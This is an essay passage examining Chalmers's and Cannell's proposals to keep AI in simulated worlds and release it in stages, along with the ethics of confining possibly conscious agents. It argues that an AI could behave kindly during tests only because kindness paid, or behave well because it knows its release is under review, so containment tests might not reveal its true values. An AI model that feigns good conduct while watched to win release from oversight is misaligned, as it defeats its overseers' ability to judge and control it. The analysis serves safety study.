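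Chalmers also expected financial, intellectual and military competition to push developers towards ignoring safety constraints. He describes a discussion in which the consensus was that the US government would not try to prevent AI that exceeded human intelligence, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The same reasoning applies to isolation that slows a project down. A rule that bound every developer would remove the competitive disadvantage, but everyone would still lose the products that isolation prevents.

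### Letting an AI out in stages

If an AI behaved well in its virtual world, Chalmers would have its makers reduce its isolation in stages. They would first allow limited communication, and later connect the AI to physical devices in our world and give it access to its own code. If it behaved badly, they could leave it isolated. He suggests they might decide when the AIs start designing others as intelligent as themselves.

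The difficulty is that each stage gives the AI knowledge it lacked during the earlier tests. Suppose an AI treats weaker villagers kindly for 20 years. It may care about others, or it may have found that kindness benefited it in a village where everyone needed everyone else's help. Both kinds would pass the test. On release, the second kind would discover that the rewards outside are very different and that a few people control whether it keeps running.

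Even sincere good values might not transfer well to the real world. In many games, characters who die come back a few minutes later. An AI raised in such a world might think of killing as a minor inconvenience and be slow to grasp that death is permanent in the real one. It would also learn that its makers had watched it and hidden the truth from it all its life. Its earlier behaviour would not show how it would react to that, because nothing comparable could have happened to it.

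The makers could tell one copy of the AI the truth while it was still contained, and keep a saved copy that did not know. If the informed copy reacted badly, they could return to the saved one, which is impossible with a person. But the informed copy would know that people were deciding whether to release it, so it might behave well for that reason. The researchers would also remember anything it had told them, even after it was deleted.

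To be useful, a released AI would then have to study our world in detail. If it did so through further training, its weights would change, and the deployed AI would differ from the one that passed the tests. The makers would have to repeat the tests throughout that training, and each time the AI would know more about its makers. Isolation would still be valuable because it would give them a chance to reject obviously bad designs early.

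### What the makers might owe a contained AI

Chalmers says that switching off a virtual world would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants are conscious. He proposes slowing down the computer's clock instead and working on other AIs in the meantime. If the world ran a million times more slowly, a year in the laboratory would be about 32 seconds for its inhabitants, and they would not notice the slowdown.

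This avoids killing the inhabitants only as long as somebody keeps the computer running. If the company goes bankrupt and the machine is scrapped, they die just as they would have if someone had switched it off. A laboratory that adopted this policy would have to keep a world running indefinitely for every design it rejected.

Whether the obligation exists depends on whether the AI is conscious, and Chalmers says we have no "consciousness meter" to find out. He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a computer organised in the right way could be conscious. Others hold that only living things can be conscious. On Chalmers's view, agents like those in Cannell's plan, with minds much like ours, are among the stronger candidates, while a program that only proves theorems in propositional logic seems a much weaker one.

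The worlds that reveal most about an AI's character are therefore also the ones where testing could do the most harm. To find out how an AI uses power, the designers have to give it power over other agents it could mistreat. If the other agents in Cannell's final test can suffer, they are harmed whenever the AI chooses to rule.

Deception is a separate problem. Cannell's invented philosophies would teach the agents that nobody judges their kindness, while human judges were doing so. The makers could compare this to parents leaving young children uninformed, but the agents would be taught something false. The makers also could not ask the AI for consent, because asking would reveal that its world was artificial.

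Confining the AI is more like quarantine than imprisonment, since it has done nothing wrong and its makers confine it because they do not know whether it is dangerous. People generally accept quarantine when it is necessary, comfortable and as short as possible. The makers could make the virtual world pleasant and avoid tests that require suffering, though they would learn less. They could not honestly promise a short stay, because a design that failed its tests might never be safe to release.
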